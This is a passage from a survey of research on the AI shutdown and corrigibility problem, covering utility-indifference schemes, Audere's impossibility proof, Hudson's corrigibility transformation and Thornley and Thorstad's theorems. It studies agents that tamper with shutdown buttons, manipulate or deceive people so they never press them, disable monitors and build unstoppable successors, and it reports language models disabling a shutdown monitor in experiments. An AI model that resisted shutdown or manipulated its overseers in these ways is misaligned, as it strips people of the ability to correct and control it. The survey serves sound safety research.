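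So8res was also wary, having taken a while to notice the "managing the news" problem in the first scheme. So8res asked whether anyone could find a flaw in this one.

### The blackmail case

In the same thread, Armstrong found a problem. Suppose a press is certain, and somebody offers the agent 2 units of U_N if the button is not pressed, in exchange for 1 unit now. The agent can only lose by accepting, but whether it accepts depends on what "not pressed" refers to.

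So8res separated the button variable, which the formula sets by hand, from everything else the agent observes, including people's hands on the button. The agent values U_N in an imagined world where people press as before but the variable reads "not pressed". That gives these figures:

Refuse the deal: 0  
Accept, if repayment depends on what people do: −1  
Accept, if repayment depends on the variable: −1 + 2 = +1

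In the last case the agent pays but gets nothing back, because the variable's actual value is "pressed". Anyone who understands the formula can repeat the offer. Armstrong called this blackmail, though he said it probably needed a better word, and it is closer to a bet that the agent is sure to lose.

So8res accepted the objection. The intuitive fix was to have the agent act as if nothing else could depend on the variable, so that nobody could base an offer on it. So8res called this "horribly hacky" and expected it to be very hard to set up. Armstrong considered a rule against deals that exist only because of some property of the agent's own algorithm, but found it too rigid.

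An agent that plans around an imagined press also ignores evidence that a real one is coming. A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* described an agent that sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple, after which somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. An agent that followed the coin would average 2.5. But do() cuts the button off from its causes, so the agent treats the coin as carrying no information about the press. Whichever way the coin lands, it values a paperclip at 0.5 × 3 and a staple at 0.5 × 2, so it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5.

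Another commenter replied that the designers had asked for this behavior, since the coin matters only through the button. That is true of the formula, but the behavior is a serious defect in an off-switch, because the designers would like the agent to start winding down safely when it sees them reaching for the button.

### Taylor's three-sided die

In 2016 Taylor replaced the imagined press with a real but very rare event. A hidden three-sided die almost always lands on a side that leaves the button working normally. With a tiny probability it lands on a second side, and a mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes. With the same tiny probability it lands on the third, and a mechanism pushes the button down by itself. The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility function is:

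U = 0.5 × U_N if the mechanism holds the button up  
U = 0.5 × U_S if the mechanism pushes it down  
U = 0 otherwise

The agent's utility is therefore nearly always zero whatever it does, and only the two rare cases can affect its choices. In both, a mechanism controls the button, so the agent has no reason to push it or guard it. Until the agent sees whether the button is pressed, it maximizes the average of U_N and U_S. If the button goes down, only the case with U_S still matters, so the agent shuts down. If the button stays up, it follows U_N. Taylor expected such an agent to gather resources early and put off important decisions until it had seen whether the button was pressed.

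*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* applies a similar device to a robot at a concert. The robot is supposed to give wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and it later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It gets more reward by giving everybody a wristband. Humans check the identity cards of a random 1 percent of guests and correct any mistakes. If the reward for serving drinks depends only on the checked guests, the robot gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands, so it goes back to judging people's ages.

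Taylor found two failures. One is that the agent makes bad bets, because in the cases it cares about, the button has nothing to do with what people want. Suppose a programmer's finger is already on the button, and the agent is offered a bet that wins 4 if the button stays up and loses 3 if it goes down, in money that is equally useful under both goals. The agent values the bet at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and accepts, then almost certainly loses 3. This repeats the blackmail case with real events instead of imagined ones.

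The other failure, which Yudkowsky pointed out, is more dangerous, and Armstrong's 2015 scheme has it too. The agent cares about U_N only where the button refuses to go down, and people whose button fails will turn to other means, such as bombs in Taylor's example. Let normal work be worth 10 if people leave the agent alone and 2 if they bomb it, and let there be a 40 percent chance that they try to press. By manipulating them beforehand, at a cost of 1, the agent can make sure that they never resist. Under U_N, the sums are:

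Leave people alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8  
Manipulate them: 9

The agent is therefore indifferent to the button but has a strong interest in the minds of the people around it. These people could promise not to use bombs if the button failed, but Taylor thought this was brittle and unrealistic. Taylor attributed both problems to the agent ignoring almost everything that is likely to happen. Taylor suspected that a better scheme would have to avoid causal counterfactuals, but was unsure whether one existed.

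## An impossibility proof and new claims of a solution, 2023 to 2026

Taylor's agent accepts bets it is almost certain to lose, and Armstrong's 2015 agent will risk 1,000 to win 1. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023), published on LessWrong in May 2023, helps explain why such bets recur. It argues that an agent that never gives up anything to influence its button must sometimes make bad bets, unless its preferences are circular.

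The proof concerns a utility function U and an event, such as a button press, to which the agent should be indifferent. It uses two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher expected U than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, even if the two actions make the event more or less likely.

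An agent that violates weak indifference is willing to do worse whether or not the event happens, in order to change how likely the event is.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war and one of them will win. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He also argues for peace so persuasively that the country he visits will probably surrender. In the table, NS means sending him to Northland with a bet on Southland.

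| Action | Chance that Northland wins | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 90% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The agent prefers NS to NN by sane pure bets, because the odds of the war are the same and 0.8 is more than 0.1. It prefers SS to NS by weak indifference, because SS is better by 0.1 whoever wins. It also prefers SN to SS by sane pure bets and NN to SN by weak indifference, so its preferences form a cycle. Audere can build a similar example for any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different values.

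One reader suggested tossing a coin to choose between NS and SN. This also has an expected U of 0.8, and it gives each country an even chance of winning. But it only adds a fifth option, and the circle among the other four remains. Another reader broke the circle with an agent that cares only about what happens if its switch stays on. Someone replied that this agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody would press the shutdown button. The second reader was less troubled by this, and did not want an AI with a shutdown button to plan to do well after a press.

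A third reader doubted that sane pure bets was desirable. Suppose an AI is tasked with making people more intelligent. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or it can release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance that someone presses the button is close to zero either way, and the virus works sooner, so under sane pure bets the AI should release it. The condition depends on how likely a press is, but not on what the agent did to make it unlikely. Even an agent that somehow met both conditions could therefore be dangerous.

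A design has to break at least one of the conditions, but Audere does not conclude that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. Audere recommends looking for designs that break the conditions in limited ways that are not dangerous.

### Two kinds of compensation in Audere's table

The table can show which condition an existing scheme breaks. Let a Northland win stand for an unpressed button and a Southland win for a press. Let U be U_N, with the figures for a press showing what U_N would be worth if the agent went on pursuing it. The two main kinds of compensation then value the four actions like this:

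| Action | Chance of a press | 2015 compensation term | Compensation for each observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With the 2015 term, the agent considers only the value of U_N if nobody presses the button. It ranks NN first and NS last, although a press is 90 percent likely after either and NS has the better bet. This satisfies weak indifference but not sane pure bets. In Audere's more extreme version, the agent accepts a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is. It would accept even if the bet stayed in a sealed container until long afterwards and could not influence anyone's decision to press.

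Compensation for each observation gives the agent what it could still have got under U_N after the press that actually happened. The agent therefore values actions at their ordinary expected value under U_N, and it bets sensibly. But it values NS at 0.8 and SS at 0.1. Both actions include a bet on a press, and NS yields 0.1 less whether or not the press occurs, but it raises the chance of a press from 10 to 90 percent. The agent will therefore accept a lower payoff in both cases to make its own shutdown more likely. If it has bet against a press, it will accept a loss to prevent one, because it prefers SN to NN. Holtman's simulated agent similarly tampered with its button because doing so raised its output.

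### Alice and Bob in London

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025), posted on LessWrong that September, includes online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The material presents the switch problem as unsolved. A commenter disagreed, saying that Armstrong's utility indifference, with a known tweak to stop the agent managing the news, "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching goals without giving the AI a reason to control the button.

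In the commenter's example, Bob is on his way to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice is elsewhere, carrying a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses the button, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes to make up for the difference. Suppose he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, with an hour to go before midnight. He expects £40 if nobody presses the button, and £30 plus £10 in compensation if somebody does. The calculation uses his position and the traffic at the moment of the press, so this is compensation for each observation. Bob can't make up for time lost in a traffic jam by getting someone to press the button, because his compensation already takes the jam into account.

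The commenter acknowledges that Bob will not spend even a second preparing for a change of destination. He would take the fastest way to the bridge even if a slightly slower route passed close to both landmarks. Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper describes this neglect, so the commenter's narrow problem leaves out the requirement that successors remain stoppable.

Even the narrow claim fails if pressing the button affects Bob's journey to the bridge. Suppose a press also turns every traffic light on that route green, cutting the journey to 10 minutes. After a press, Bob's compensation is £20 and he expects £50 in all, so he would willingly spend five minutes getting the transmitter away from Alice. The designers could instead base his compensation on the journey he would have had without a press. Then he would have no reason to touch the button, but he would accept a bet that wins him £1 if nobody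 presses it and loses him £1,000 if somebody does, because the compensation would cover the loss.

In the commenter's own version, nothing on the way to the bridge depends on the button, so the claim holds. It is less likely to hold for an AI that works among people, because people will probably treat the AI differently after the button is pressed. Nobody, including Soares, had replied to the comment by August 2026.

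Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, had already worked out conditions under which the 2015 compensation is safe. The main ones are that an agent that ignores the possibility of shutdown must still be able to obey, as must its subagents, and that it must leave people alert enough to request a shutdown whenever they need one. If do() replaces compensation, an obedient course of action only has to exist, but the designers must still assume that people stay alert.

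### Hudson's free refusal

The method in Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) lets the agent refuse an update but removes its reason to do so. An update is any change of goal that people send through a channel the designers chose for that purpose, and a shutdown counts as one. The method applies to nearly any goal.

Each action now includes a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives while the agent is carrying it out. Refusing costs nothing, so the agent has no reason to spend resources on stopping people from sending updates. Hudson also makes the agent short-sighted, so that it cares only about the reward for its current action. That reward is a prediction of how much the original goal would earn from then on, which keeps the agent's behaviour sensible over the long run. The prediction always assumes that the agent refuses updates, even when it accepts them, and a small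 bonus, δ, then makes accepting the better choice:

Reward for action a = Q(a, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates  
Reward for action a = Q(a, refusing updates) if it refuses them

Q is the expected total reward under the original goal, with later rewards counting for less.

Hudson's example is a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. To reach its target, the agent must cross a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request. A button away from the direct route disables the tile. An ordinary agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If it cannot refuse, it makes a detour to press the button, and if it gets a reward for shutting down, it keeps returning to the tile until a request comes. The following illustrative values, with a bonus of 0.5, show how the transformation changes its choice:

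| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept shutdown | 3 | 10.5 |
| Disable the tile first and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile first and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown request if one arrives. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so the bonus gives it no reason to trigger one.

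Hudson's main theorem covers every goal that gives no intrinsic value to which goal the agent has. The transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions would stay the same if it were certain to keep its goal through every update. Until the first request arrives, an agent with the transformed goal also achieves the original goal as well as an unmodified agent does. This comparison assumes that the world responds the same way to both agents, although Hudson expects people to cooperate more with the corrigible one. Hudson also shows that no other corrigible goal performs better.

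The theorem leaves some reasons to interfere with updates. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that an agent that loses nothing by blocking updates has no strict reason to avoid blocking them, so the designers must ensure that it loses at least a little by disrupting the channel. The agent also chooses its actions as if it would keep its original goal, so in Audere's table it assigns 0.8 to NS and 0.1 to SS, as it would with compensation for each observation. If a shutdown request would serve its original goal, the agent will accept some loss to bring one about. And since Q is calculated as if the agent refuses the request, the agent has the same reason as Armstrong's 2015 agent to keep people from making one, because they might react to a refusal by looking for another way to stop it. Hudson's definition of corrigibility does not rule this out, because it concerns only the agent's interest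 in keeping its goal.

The basic transformation does not make the agent build stoppable successors. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates, then subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that does not both accept updates and pass this property on. The penalty exceeds the largest possible difference in value between two actions, so creating such an agent is never worthwhile. This meets the fourth desideratum, but only if the designers can list the forbidden actions in advance. Hudson assumes such a list and suggests that, for now, it could consist of training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The theorem for this version also guarantees no loss of performance, but only when the penalty is counted as part of performance. By the original goal alone, the agent may give up a great deal to avoid creating an unstoppable assistant.

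Hudson tested the basic transformation on small neural networks in a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, each of which worked 90 percent of the time. The agent was supposed to disable the tile outside the approved channel and accept shutdown from the other. Across 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted shutdown 89 percent of the time, about as often as the tile worked. None of the four alternatives exceeded 9.4 percent. Agents with no way to refuse shutdown pressed the button for the approved tile in 62.5 percent of runs. When neither tile was working, all the transformed agents reached the target.

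The transformation showed less of an advantage in a second experiment. Agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made them avoid unripe fruit. In a setting with plenty of fruit, transformed agents accepted updates 98 percent of the time, agents with a large reward for being updated 96 percent, and ordinary agents 5 percent. But the agents rewarded for being updated often passed up ripe fruit to get their update sooner, a flaw the transformation avoids. Hudson also gave language models the transformed goal in their instructions, which reduced the rate at which they disabled a monitor that could shut them down. That rate fell from 73 to 1 percent. None of these experiments involved successor agents.

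### Whether the premises are right

Another commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected that the 2015 paper considers only agents that maximise expected utility, and thought the arguments for this restriction were weak. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves results for a wider class of agents. In the First Theorem, an agent can leave its button alone or make a press less or more likely. It will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

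The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of an outcome it prefers, and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. The agent loses no utility by tampering in this setting, but by the Third Theorem even a slightly patient agent will sometimes give up utility now to control a later press, and a more patient agent will give up more.

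The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that an agent can rarely lack a preference if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose such an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts when the lives are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent must prefer one life to the other in at least 30 of them.

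Thornley therefore proposes giving up completeness. The agent can then have a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Unlike exact indifference, such a gap can remain when either option improves slightly. If the agent has preferences only between lives of the same length, finding an extra fact in the long life does not make it prefer that life to the short one.

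A commenter in the same LessWrong thread pointed out that such an agent still needs a rule for choosing when it has no preference, and that only some rules would keep it stoppable. Hudson objects that Thornley's later version of the proposal treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether the First Theorem describes an agent that people have asked to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat something unpleasant it has found, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running, but no longer prefer this once somebody asks it to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so it changes what the agent expects to happen. It can also change which outcomes the agent values, because an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent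 between obeying a request and resisting it. This second change violates Thornley's condition that the agent does not care about tampering for its own sake. Thorstad accepts that agents will not always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe.

This is a reasonable challenge to using the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely. It helps less with the switch problem, where the designers do not trust U_N and so cannot rely on it to include respect for people's wishes. Also, as a commenter on Audere's proof observed, an agent that wants to keep running, but would stop if its users wanted it to, has a reason to make sure they never want it to, even before anyone makes a request. It could do this by being helpful or by deceiving them about how helpful it is.

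Thorstad also drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues had a different case in mind, in which the agent does harm to get its button pressed. An agent that honestly reports a danger and leaves the decision to people seems acceptable, but a rule that allows this would have to forbid threats and sabotage.

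Thorstad's final objection is that Thornley's alternative makes agents less useful. In one gridworld, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained to have no preference between games of different lengths chooses between them at random, and would do so however many coins the longer game offered. Some of this loss is intended, since an agent that prefers longer games has a reason to resist shutdown. But a longer life can give an agent more time to do good, and this agent places no value on that. Thorstad argues that designers need better evidence about how often agents would resist shutdown before they can judge whether the loss is worth accepting.
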